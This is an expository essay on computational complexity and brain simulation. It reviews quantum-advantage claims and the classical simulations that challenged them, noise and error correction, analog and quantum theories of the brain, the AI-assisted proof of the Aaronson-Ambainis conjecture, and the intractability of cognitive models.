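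D-Wave, a Canadian company, builds quantum annealers, which have thousands of qubits but can't run arbitrary circuits. In an annealer, a network of interacting qubits evolves while the operator slowly changes the forces on them. In 2025 D-Wave used one to simulate how certain disordered magnets change over time. According to Slashdot's summary, D-Wave claimed that its machine took less than 20 minutes to do what would take a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory nearly a million years.

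Physicists at Boston University and the Flatiron Institute in New York had a rival simulation within days of D-Wave's publication, and *Science* published it in May 2026. They adapted an algorithm from the 1980s, belief propagation, and ran it on a conventional computer, according to the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy’* (2026). Each table in the network sends its neighbours a short summary of what lies behind it, and the tables update these summaries until they stop changing, so the whole network never has to be merged. The result is exact when the network branches like a tree, without loops, and usually a good approximation when loops matter little (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, *Quantum Advantage*, 2026). The simulation was more accurate than the annealer in many cases, according to Physics World's *No quantum advantage (yet)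 in the world of tensor networks*.

D-Wave stands by its claim. In a statement that 01net reprinted under the title *D-Wave's Quantum Supremacy Result Stands*, the company said the physicists had left out its most complex lattice, its largest three-dimensional cases and some of its measurements. If that is accurate, the simulation refutes the claim of "nearly a million years" for part of the experiment but leaves it open for the hardest part.

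### IBM, Chicago and a simulation on eight GPUs

Nobody can check a circuit that is too hard to simulate. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), at IBM and the University of Chicago, tried to solve this problem in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. They started with a circuit of Clifford gates. A classical computer can work out what such a circuit should do, so they could measure its fidelity directly. They used a few extra qubits to detect errors and discarded every run in which an error was detected. In their main experiment, they kept about one run in 2,600.

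The researchers then make the circuit hard to simulate by inserting T gates, which lie outside the Clifford set. They place each T gate where it doesn't change the check qubits' results. The checks therefore catch the same errors as before, and the fidelity of the easy circuit gives a lower limit for the fidelity of the hard one.

On 30 July IBM (2026) announced that a 70-qubit circuit of this kind had run in about 15 minutes, and that leading classical methods would take infeasibly long. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, found that the circuit's layout makes it easier to simulate classically. The qubits form a line and pass through 70 layers of two-qubit gates. A simulation that proceeds layer by layer must store up to 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Manabe and colleagues instead worked from one end of the line to the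 other, storing a table that covers all the layers at once. This table needs only 2³⁵ entries, however many T gates the circuit contains. On 256 GPUs, they calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37.3 minutes. They projected that producing equally good samples from scratch would take 10.6 minutes.

The IBM and Chicago researchers then made the three co-authors and joined the ends of the line into a ring, which rules out the sweep that needed little computation. The revised circuit has 64 qubits and 314 T gates. The chip produced 1,389 samples in about 14 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.349. One family of classical methods splits the T gates into Clifford pieces. By the formula that Martiel and colleagues quote, it would need about 2^(0.228 × 314), or 4 × 10²¹, pieces. Manabe and colleagues also judged that their own approach could not feasibly simulate the ring.

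In November, Qiu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities simulated it on eight GPUs in a single machine. The simulation took 864 seconds, compared with 870 on IBM's chip, and its samples had a fidelity of at least 0.908. For each sample, they set 44 of the 64 bits by fair coin flips, which is nearly right for such a scrambled state, and used a tensor network to calculate the probabilities of the other 20. To measure the error this caused, they picked 64 samples before the run and recalculated them at higher precision. With so few checks, they could not have certified a fidelity above 0.911 even if the simulation had been perfect.

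The check qubits made the circuit easy to simulate. An early error spreads to many qubits by the end of the circuit, so the checks detect almost everything that happens early on. That leaves very few early positions where a T gate would go undetected. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of 73 layers and only one was in the first 50. Late T gates have little time to affect other qubits and add very little to the size of the tables. When Qiu and colleagues moved just six of the gates to random positions in the first half, their program could no longer handle the simulation.

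Qiu and colleagues also simulated an earlier 70-qubit circuit from the same project, which had no T gates inside it but ended with a measurement outside the Clifford set. The experimenters had estimated that a classical simulation would take up to 10²⁵ seconds, more than 10¹⁷ years. Qiu and colleagues produced the same number of samples as the chip in 1,265 seconds, compared with the chip's 1,950, and with no approximation apart from rounding. Their method relies on the qubits being as strongly entangled as possible. In such a state, one half of the qubits considered alone behaves like 35 fair coins. A program can simulate those coin tosses and then calculate the 2³⁵ amplitudes of the other half, which fit in the memory of two GPUs. The high estimates had come from this strong entanglement, because the standard method, whose running time IBM's side had estimated, takes longer as entanglement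 grows.

Within a week of the ring simulation, the experimenters posted a new 64-qubit circuit with 35 T gates in its first 35 layers. The best order that Qiu and colleagues could find for it requires a table with 2⁶¹ entries, while their program can handle about 2⁴⁰. But the new circuit's verification was weaker, with a certified fidelity of only 0.162.

### The claims that still stand

Google's larger random circuits are still ahead of classical simulations. In December 2024 the company said its 105-qubit Willow chip had taken under five minutes to do a sampling task that would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years. The simulations that overtook Sycamore don't extend to circuits of that size.

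Google's "quantum echoes" experiment on Willow, from 2025, also stands. The chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. Doing this twice gives a quantity especially sensitive to interference. The result is a single number, so another quantum computer could confirm it, unlike a list of random strings. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026), a paper from Google's side, estimates that a classical simulation of 65 qubits would take more than 13,000 times as long as the chip, and reports that the method that did well against D-Wave fails here. In November, *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) gave a polynomial-time classical method for the same kind of quantity when the qubits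 form a line. It leaves open the case where they form a grid, as Google's do.

The newest experiment is the Nighthawk one by Sedrakyan and colleagues, who mostly work for the company BlueQubit. In September they reported that IBM's chip had done in 19 seconds what might take a supercomputer a century (Starr, 2026, *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer a Century*). In their 1 December version, which uses 78 qubits and 40 cycles, the chip took 22 seconds. They estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need more than 1,200 years, even with unlimited memory. Other researchers have had little time to challenge that estimate.

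IBM made two other announcements on 30 July. With the company Qedma, it used up to 74 qubits to simulate a magnet-like system that receives regular kicks. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026) reports that the 51-qubit results agree with classical calculations up to about the 11th kick, after which the classical methods become unreliable. With the company Algorithmiq, IBM simulated an irregular material, and it says that no classical method has reproduced the full range of results in the eight months since the problem went public. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) notes that neither result comes with the theoretical hardness argument that supports the Chicago experiment. Their evidence is weaker because it shows only that the classical methods tried so far became unreliable.

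A similar claim has already been overturned this year. An IBM chip took 166 seconds to simulate electrons hopping on a lattice, and an earlier attempt on classical computers had been 36 times slower. *Fast classical simulation of ‘Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models…’* (2026) reports that at most 120 GPUs calculated all 7,260 measured quantities in less time than the chip took.

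Aaronson wrote in August that, barring a breakthrough in complexity theory, the reality of quantum advantage was "no longer a live question". A commenter replied that a toaster also predicts how bread turns into toast more accurately than any supercomputer, and asked whether the toaster had achieved a computational advantage. This objection is reasonable for experiments in which a device mainly simulates something very like itself, but it is weaker for programmable chips, which can run any circuit up to a certain size and quality, while a toaster performs only one process. There are also theoretical reasons to expect the computation needed to simulate quantum circuits to grow exponentially, and nobody has offered such reasons for toasting bread.

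### Does noise rescue the thesis?

The experiments so far have a fixed size, while the extended thesis is about how computing time grows with the size of the problem. The thesis could survive if errors always overwhelmed quantum computers as they got bigger, and Gil Kalai has argued for many years that they will. In his view, devices without error correction are so noisy that their output belongs to a very weak complexity class, which ordinary computers handle easily. He expects that such devices can't achieve quantum error correction, because it requires even better qubits than quantum advantage does.

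In 2022, Dorit Aharonov and colleagues made part of this picture rigorous by finding a polynomial-time classical algorithm for sampling from random circuits in which every gate has a fixed chance of error. The algorithm writes an output probability as a sum over paths, each of which records the qubits that carry information from one layer to the next. Noise shrinks a path's contribution by a constant factor for every qubit involved, so the algorithm can ignore paths that involve many qubits and add up the rest. It needs the output probabilities to be anti-concentrated, a property that the hardness arguments also rely on. Random circuit sampling without error correction therefore can't refute the extended thesis as circuits grow. The algorithm is impractical for simulating actual chips, though, because the polynomial has an enormous exponent when the error rate is low. Aharonov is also on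 the Qedma team that claimed a quantum advantage this July.

Error correction is the answer to both arguments, because it stops errors from building up as a computation grows. It spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Check measurements then show where an error occurred without revealing the information itself, which would destroy it. In theory, if the physical error rate is below a threshold, the logical error rate falls exponentially as the code gets larger. Google observed this with codes of three increasing sizes, and each step up roughly halved the logical error rate. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) describes a machine that ran circuits on 48 logical qubits made from up to 280 atoms.

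These results are strong evidence against the prediction that error correction will fail, but none of them is yet a large error-corrected computation. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) points out that Google's largest code only stored information, with the errors worked out afterwards, and that the 48-qubit machine detected errors and discarded bad runs without correcting them. Discarding runs becomes impractical as circuits grow. Aaronson also puts scalable error correction in the future.

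### How much to trust a quoted classical time

An experimenter's estimate that a classical computer would need 10,000 years is an upper bound, because it is based on the best method the experimenter knows and a better method can only lower it. The table compares some of these estimates with what later simulations achieved.

| Quantum experiment | Time on the quantum device | Quoted classical cost | Later classical simulation |
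|---|---|---|---|
| Google Sycamore, 53 qubits | 200 seconds | 10,000 years | Under 200 seconds on 1,432 GPUs |
| IBM, 70 qubits, no T gates | 1,950 seconds | Up to 10²⁵ seconds | 1,265 seconds on 8 GPUs |
| IBM and Chicago, 70 qubits in a line | 16 minutes | "Infeasible" | 37 minutes on 256 GPUs (probabilities of the published samples) |
| IBM and Chicago, 64 qubits in a ring | 870 seconds | "Infeasible" | 864 seconds on 8 GPUs |
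| Electrons on a lattice, IBM chip | 166 seconds | 36 times longer | Under 166 seconds on at most 120 GPUs |

In the most extreme case, the quoted estimate of the computation needed was too high by a factor of almost 10²². Sedrakyan and colleagues call all their own estimates upper bounds. When they let their software search for only a few minutes on a single processor core, it overestimated the computation needed for known circuits by a factor of between a hundred and a hundred thousand. So an estimate can be badly wrong even when someone has the right general method, because they didn't look long enough for a good way to apply it.

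None of these simulations restores the extended thesis, though. The method that Qiu and colleagues used on the 70-qubit circuit takes time and memory proportional to about 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. It needs 256 gibibytes for 70 qubits, 8 tebibytes for 80 and 256 tebibytes for 90, so a somewhat larger chip of the same quality would be too large for it to simulate. Restoring the thesis would require a polynomial-time classical method for simulating every quantum circuit that can physically be built. If error correction works at scale, that method would also have to factor large numbers quickly.

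No one can prove that the thesis is false, either. An ordinary computer with polynomial memory and exponential time can simulate any quantum computer. A proof that it can't do so in polynomial time would also show that some problems solvable with polynomial memory can't be solved in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to prove. The thesis is probably false, given Shor's algorithm, the sampling arguments and the progress in error correction.

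For a forecaster, the contests between quantum computers and classical simulations are mainly useful as a record of how estimates of required computation change. An estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain also applies to one particular method, and doesn't establish how much the most efficient method would need. The failure of the extended Church-Turing thesis would make brains computationally demanding to imitate only if they used the quantum effects that are hard to simulate.

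## Is there anything in the brain that an ordinary computer could not imitate cheaply?

One way to show that a computer can imitate a brain is to show that it can simulate the brain's physics. In the usual argument, the computer divides the brain into small pieces and time into short steps. At each step, it works out the next state of every piece from the present states of that piece and its neighbours. The total work is the number of pieces times the number of steps times the work per piece at each step, so a brain twice as large would take only twice as much computation.

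The argument relies on four claims:

- Each piece of the brain directly affects only the pieces near it.
- The brain has a finite size and a finite amount of energy, so it can hold only a finite amount of information.
- Noise drowns out very small differences, so the computer needs to store each quantity to only a limited number of digits.
- Quantum superpositions do not extend over many pieces at once.

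The first claim is the safest. Hormones and electric fields reach distant cells, but they get there by spreading through the space in between. Even if every piece affected every other piece directly, the computation would grow only as the square of the number of pieces, which is still polynomial.

The second claim is also well supported, but it is little help in estimating cost. Aaronson's 2005 survey, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, quotes a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived for the information inside a sphere of given energy and radius. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain, the limit is about 2 × 10⁴² bits. No computer could store that much, so a practical simulation would have to leave out almost all of the detail. Whether it could do so safely depends on the third and fourth claims, and critics have challenged both.

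### Gears and voltages

The voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain vary continuously, while a digital computer works with 0s and 1s. In *The Complexity of Analog Computation* (1986), Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson asked whether continuous devices could solve NP-complete problems efficiently. They designed a machine for 3-SAT out of shafts, gears and cams. The angles of the shafts represent the variables, and the gears enforce the conditions. The operator tries to turn one last shaft, which moves only if some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies the formula. The machine has only polynomially many parts, so on paper it solves an NP-complete problem efficiently.

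Vergis and his co-authors drew the opposite conclusion. If P ≠ NP and the extended Church-Turing thesis holds for such devices, the machine must need an exponential amount of some resource, such as time, force or precision. They argue that precision is hard to increase because a number with L binary digits has 2ᴸ possible values, so each further digit requires a scale twice as long or a reading twice as fine, whereas a digital machine needs only one more component. Someone who can read a shaft's angle to the nearest degree, for example, can tell only 360 values apart, fewer than nine binary digits can represent.

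They also proved that digital computers can efficiently simulate analog devices described by well-behaved differential equations. The computer starts from the device's initial state, calculates how fast each quantity is changing, moves everything forward by a small time step h, and repeats. After a time T, the error from using finite steps is at most

h × R × (e^(λT) − 1) / 2λ,

where R is the largest acceleration of the quantities and λ limits how quickly two nearby states can move apart. For fixed λ and T, the number of steps needed is polynomial in R and in the accuracy required.

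One objection is that following one exact course of brain activity could take an enormous number of steps because of the exponential factor e^(λT). If λ is 10 per second, this factor is about 22,000 after one second and about 3 × 10⁴³ after ten. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, and parts of the brain may be chaotic.

But random molecular motion disturbs the brain too, so its course is not fixed to that precision. A simulation only has to produce each kind of behaviour with the right probability, much as a weather model can produce realistic storms without predicting the date of the next one. Suppose bell-shaped random jitter of typical size s independently disturbs every quantity at every step, and the simulation adds the same jitter but also makes a calculation error of at most e each time. The probability of any outcome then shifts by at most about 0.4 × e/s for each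 quantity and step, and these shifts add up instead of multiplying. With 10¹⁴ synapses and a million steps, keeping the total shift below 1% requires calculating each quantity to about 72 binary digits beyond the size of the jitter. Real neural noise is less regular than this, but the example shows why chaos need not make the computation required for a simulation grow exponentially.

### Do soap bubbles solve hard problems?

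People have often suggested that physical systems solve NP-hard problems quickly by settling into their lowest-energy state. One such problem is to find the shortest network of straight lines that joins a set of points, where the lines may also meet at extra points. According to computer science folklore, if you put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, the film that forms between the pegs is the shortest network. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor argued from this that P = NP, since a computer could simulate the soap.

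Aaronson bought glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap and tried the experiment with three to seven pegs. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but it did worse with more. Dipping the same arrangement of pegs twice could give two different networks, and some networks didn't connect all the pegs. Even with four or five pegs, the film sometimes started as a poor network and took around ten seconds to improve.

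The film stops at a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change would shorten, just as a rock can rest in a crevice even though there is lower ground beyond the ridge. Proteins fold quickly and reliably, probably because evolution selected ones that don't get stuck. If an engineer designed a protein to encode a hard 3-SAT formula, we would have no reason to expect it to fold as well.

Networks modelled on neurons behave similarly. In the 1980s John Hopfield and David Tank designed an analog circuit that searches for short delivery rounds by settling into a low-energy state. Vergis and colleagues report that in tests with 10 and 30 cities, it consistently found good rounds but not the shortest ones. A brain that works by settling into low-energy states would presumably have the same limitation.

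### Weights with infinitely many digits

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then replaces a total below 0 with 0 and a total above 1 with 1. Such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if the weights are fractions, but they can do more if the weights can be any real numbers, because a single weight can then have infinitely many digits that follow no rule. For instance, the nth digit could record whether the nth computer program ever halts, which no Turing machine can work out in general. The network reads the answers off the weight, so they have to be there from the start.

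Even these networks probably can't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, showed that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if the networks could do so. They also proposed that no reasonable analog computer is more powerful than their networks, apart from a polynomial difference in speed.

Noise removes the extra power. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that with any reasonable kind of noise, however weak, such networks can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. This holds even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers, however long the network runs, and it also applies to networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as most brain cells do. A finite automaton can check whether a string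 contains an even number of 1s, but not whether the brackets match in strings of every length, which requires counting without limit.

Common kinds of noise are even more damaging. Maass and Sontag found in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with bell-curve noise can't even do everything that finite automata can. For example, they can't reliably report the first symbol of an arbitrarily long string, because at every step there is some chance that noise will erase the memory of it.

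These theorems imply that a brain has no more computational power than a digital computer, but they don't imply that simulating a brain takes little computation. A laptop is also a finite automaton, since its memory is limited, yet it has an astronomical number of possible states. The jitter calculation is more informative about how much computation a simulation would need.

### Quantum effects in the brain

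The chemistry of neurons, like all chemistry, depends on quantum mechanics, but that alone doesn't make a brain hard to simulate. If entanglement never spread beyond groups of ten two-state particles, describing each group would take only 1,024 amplitudes, and the total would grow in proportion to the number of groups. Simulating a brain would take an exponential amount of computation only if very many particles stayed entangled long enough to affect what the brain does. Collisions with surrounding molecules normally destroy such states, a process called decoherence.

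Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem led him to look for a physical process that no computer can simulate. In the 1990s he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move material. In their theory, the proteins in these tubes enter quantum superpositions that last until an effect of gravity makes them collapse, and the collapses produce conscious moments. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer given enough time, so Penrose also needs the collapse to follow new physics that is uncomputable.

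In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long quantum superpositions in the brain could last. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be in two places at once, and collisions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules he found about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule time is too short by a factor of at least ten billion.

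Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. He had assumed that something moves 24 nanometres along the tube, whereas in the theory the proteins shift by only about the width of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that ions and ordered water around the tubes might extend this a thousandfold, into the range of neural activity. Tegmark's figure does depend heavily on what one assumes is in superposition. But the corrected times are still too short without the extra shielding, which was a conjecture.

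In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher made a different proposal, based on the spin of phosphorus nuclei. Spin is a quantum property that makes a nucleus act like a tiny magnet, and the surroundings of a phosphorus nucleus barely disturb its spin. Fisher suggested that an enzyme releases pairs of phosphate ions with entangled spins, and that clusters of calcium phosphate carry these ions into different neurons. When clusters later join and break up, they would release calcium and so influence which neurons fire together. He estimated that the entanglement could last for many hours. In 2018 Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated an upper limit of 37 minutes and argued that the true figure was probably much lower. Shivang Agarwal and colleagues simulated the clusters in 2023 and found that entanglement between them lasts less than a second, although in a smaller type of cluster it could last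 for hundreds of seconds.

Recent experiments have tested parts of these proposals:

- In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas. The rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. This suggests that the gas acts partly through microtubules, but the researchers did not measure any quantum state, and microtubules also have ordinary jobs in neurons.
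- Nathan Babcock and colleagues (2024) measured how efficiently proteins re-emit ultraviolet light. Assembled microtubules did so more efficiently than their separate building blocks, which fits a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. The experiment used purified proteins, and it did not show that neurons use this light to compute anything.
- Joshua Straub and colleagues, including Fisher, reported in 2025 that the amount of calcium phosphate that forms in a solution depends on which isotope of lithium it contains. The two isotopes have different nuclear spins, as Fisher's idea requires, but they also have different masses. This was a test of the chemistry outside the brain.

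These results make it more plausible that quantum effects in biological material are worth studying, but they are far from showing that a brain performs quantum computation.

### If the brain were a quantum computer

If someone did find such a computation, a machine that copied it might need quantum hardware, which would be expensive and would push back the date in any forecast that assumed ordinary chips. Brain-level AI would still be possible, because engineers already build quantum computers, and the brain would be proof that the kind needed can work at body temperature.

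It also would not give people a general ability to solve NP-hard problems. A quantum computer can put all 2ⁿ candidate solutions into superposition, but a measurement reveals only one of them. In 1994 Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that a quantum computer searching N unsorted items for a marked one has to consult the list about √N times. Trying every assignment to a formula with n variables therefore takes about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ. For 100 variables that is about 10¹⁵ steps instead of 10³⁰, but for 200 variables it is about 10³⁰ steps again. A quantum algorithm could do better only by exploiting the problem's structure.

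Changing quantum mechanics, as Penrose proposes, could have larger effects. The limit on search depends on amplitudes evolving linearly, so that the branches of a superposition can't influence one another. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that a small nonlinear term would let an error-free machine solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Aaronson doubts that they have shown the same for machines that make errors, and notes that most nonlinear theories of this kind would also allow faster-than-light signals.

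### Quantum savings need structure

Large quantum speed-ups seem to require inputs with a special pattern. A proof released in November 2026 confirms one version of this idea by settling a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about how often a computer has to read its input. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. An ordinary computer opens one box per read, while a quantum read can act on a superposition of many boxes without revealing everything inside them. When the contents repeat at regular intervals, as in Shor's factoring algorithm, a quantum computer can find the interval with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

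The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s. If a quantum algorithm answers such a question with T reads, then for most strings an ordinary computer can use a number of reads polynomial in T to estimate the algorithm's probability of answering "yes".

The proof uses the fact that this probability is a polynomial in the input bits, and that no term multiplies more than 2T of them together. The influence of a bit is the average of the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates this with

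f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is only 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining polynomial is almost constant.

This method would fail if every bit could have so little influence that none was worth reading. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that this can't happen, and *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proved it. If the polynomial has degree d and variance v, and its values stay between 0 and 1, some bit has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷, however many bits there are. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the main steps. For each input string, one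 can give every bit a weight so that flipping any set of bits changes the polynomial by no more than their combined weight. For a polynomial of degree d, these weights never need to total more than a fixed multiple of d². A new inequality then shows that when the totals are small for most strings, some bit must have a large influence.

The guarantee is very weak in practice. Turturean shows that an ordinary computer needs at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ reads to estimate the probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of strings. For ten quantum reads, with ε and δ both 0.1, this limit is about 7 × 10³⁴ reads, so reading the entire string would be quicker for any string that fits in a computer.

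The theorem also doesn't affect most hoped-for uses of quantum computers. It concerns only the number of times a computer reads its input, not the rest of the computing time. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that the proof has no effect on factoring or on simulations of physics and chemistry. The theorem doesn't extend to search problems either. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found one for which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer, even though the input is random.

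What people see and hear is far from random, so the theorem can't rule out a quantum speed-up in the brain. But it makes the idea harder to defend, because a speed-up on yes-or-no questions would have to come from some particular pattern in the input. Penrose, Hameroff and Fisher concentrated on how a quantum state could survive in the brain, and did not identify such a pattern in the problems people solve.

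### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

A simulation of the brain that took little compute would be enough for brain-level AI, but it isn't necessary, because the AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does. A computer can find the shortest network between seven pegs without simulating a soap film. In the same way, the brain might do a task through a process that takes a great deal of compute to simulate, while a computer could do the same task with little compute by another method.

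Penrose chose mathematical insight as his example of something that computation can't provide. But copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, running on conventional chips, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which specialists had been trying to prove since 2008. According to PSI, the company that ran them, they had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it. So at least some high-quality mathematical research requires neither quantum hardware nor uncomputable physics, whatever human mathematicians use.

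A defender of Penrose could answer that the model doesn't understand its proof. Aaronson objected to a similar answer from Penrose in 2011. Penrose was looking for something that people can do and computers can't, but if we have to look inside the machine to decide whether it understands, the argument is no longer about what computers can do. Understanding may matter a great deal for other reasons, but it doesn't change how much computation a machine needs to do the same work.

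## Do people solve problems that are intractable for computers?

Psychologists often describe a mental ability as a function, a rule that pairs each possible input with the answer a person should reach. Many of the functions they have proposed for planning, drawing analogies, judging similarity and explaining events are NP-hard. Yet people do these things every day, often within seconds. If the proposed functions are accurate and P ≠ NP, brains can quickly solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve quickly. But people may instead be doing something easier than computing these functions, in which case computers could do it too.

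### Finding the most probable explanation

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), use the problem of finding the most probable explanation as their example. Its input has three parts: a set of hypotheses H, a set of observations E, and a network K that records how the probability of each thing depends on the others. The output is the assignment T of true or false to every hypothesis that makes

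Pr(T(H) | E, K)

as large as possible.

Suppose a lamp won't light and the fridge is silent. The hypotheses are a power cut, which has a 1% chance on any evening, and a blown bulb, which independently has a 5% chance. Either one stops the lamp, and nothing else does. A power cut always silences the fridge, which is otherwise silent half the time. Each row of the table multiplies the chances of the two hypotheses by the chances of the two observations. The last column gives that product as a share of the total for all the rows.

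| Power cut | Blown bulb | Calculation | Probability given the observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0% |
| No | Yes | 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.02475 | 71% |
| Yes | No | 0.01 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.0095 | 27% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.01 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.0005 | 1% |

The best explanation is a blown bulb and no power cut. We can't judge the two hypotheses separately, because finding a blown bulb would remove most of the reason to suspect a power cut. The table therefore needs a row for every combination of hypotheses, which means 2ⁿ rows for n hypotheses. For a doctor considering 100 conditions, any number of which a patient might have, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any supercomputer to check. If each condition affected only its own symptom, the doctor could do 100 small calculations instead. Many networks allow shortcuts of this kind, but the problem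 is NP-hard, so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP.

### The tractable cognition thesis

In 2001 the philosopher Marcello Frixione argued that minds have limited resources, so a theory that requires them to solve an intractable problem must be wrong. On this view, if a model of the mind is NP-hard, that is evidence against the model, not evidence that brains outperform computers. The P-cognition thesis holds that all mental abilities are computable in polynomial time. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), van Rooij suggested that this may be too strict and proposed a looser thesis, which allows some NP-hard functions if the inputs people meet are suitably restricted.

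The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford think intractability is much less of a problem for such models. They compare people to birds, which fly well without knowing aerodynamics. People can likewise behave as if they had calculated the best response while using a simpler procedure that evolution or learning supplied.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that the simpler procedure still has to produce the right output for each input. If the function is NP-hard, no procedure, conscious or unconscious, can do this quickly for all inputs. If evolution had stored every answer in advance, the store would have the same problem as the giant lookup table, because people understand an unlimited variety of new sentences and situations. If the simpler procedure gives different answers from the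 model, the model describes the wrong function, and psychologists should look for the one that people actually compute.

This reply is convincing as advice to psychologists, but van Rooij and colleagues overstate what NP-hardness implies. They write that every method for an NP-hard function takes exponential time and is therefore impractical for all but the smallest inputs. P ≠ NP implies only that the time grows faster than any polynomial. A brain's inputs may also be small. With 20 hypotheses, the table of explanations has about a million rows, and the theory doesn't show that this is too many for a brain. NP-hardness is therefore a good reason to doubt a model of thinking, but it refutes the model only if the inputs are large and varied.

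### When the hard part stays small

Van Rooij's looser version of the thesis uses fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time

g(k) × nᶜ,

where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and k is some other feature of the input. The function g may grow exponentially or worse. But if k is small in the situations people actually face, the method can handle very large inputs.

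For the most probable explanation, k can be the treewidth of the network, which roughly measures how far its connections are from being local. A network without loops has a treewidth of 1. A computer can work through a network one cluster of variables at a time. For each combination of values in the cluster, it records the best values for the variables it has already passed, so it never has to go back. The treewidth determines how large the clusters must be. Kwisthout and van Rooij give the time as proportional to vᵗ × n in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, where n is the number of variables, v is the number of possible values for each, and t is the treewidth. The table shows the approximate number of steps for true-or-false variables, assuming the constant of proportionality is 1.

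| Variables in the network | Treewidth 5 | Treewidth 20 | Treewidth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 10⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 10⁹ | 10²¹ |
| 10,000 | 320,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10²² |

The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of variables, but when each variable has two possible values, it doubles with each increase of one in the treewidth. The number of steps also increases with the number of possible values. A network of 1,000 variables and treewidth 5 takes 32,000 steps if each variable has two possible values and 100 million if each has ten.

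Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that people's beliefs may form networks with low treewidth. Programs that learn networks from data do better on new cases if programmers limit the treewidth, because the limit stops the program from fitting accidental patterns. Human learning presumably avoids fitting such patterns too. This argument from analogy is fairly weak.

The approach makes predictions that experiments can test. According to one well-known theory of analogy, people match the objects and relations in one situation to those in another. This matching is NP-hard in general but tractable when only a few objects have to correspond. *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* points out that people should therefore find good analogies quickly when few objects have to match, and do worse as the number grows.

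### Does approximation remove the difficulty?

Many psychologists who use probabilistic models accept that exact answers are intractable and say the mind only approximates them. Kwisthout and colleagues object that approximation can also be intractable. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard. Finding one whose probability is at least q is also NP-hard for any q between 0 and 1, so even a very low target doesn't make the problem tractable in general.

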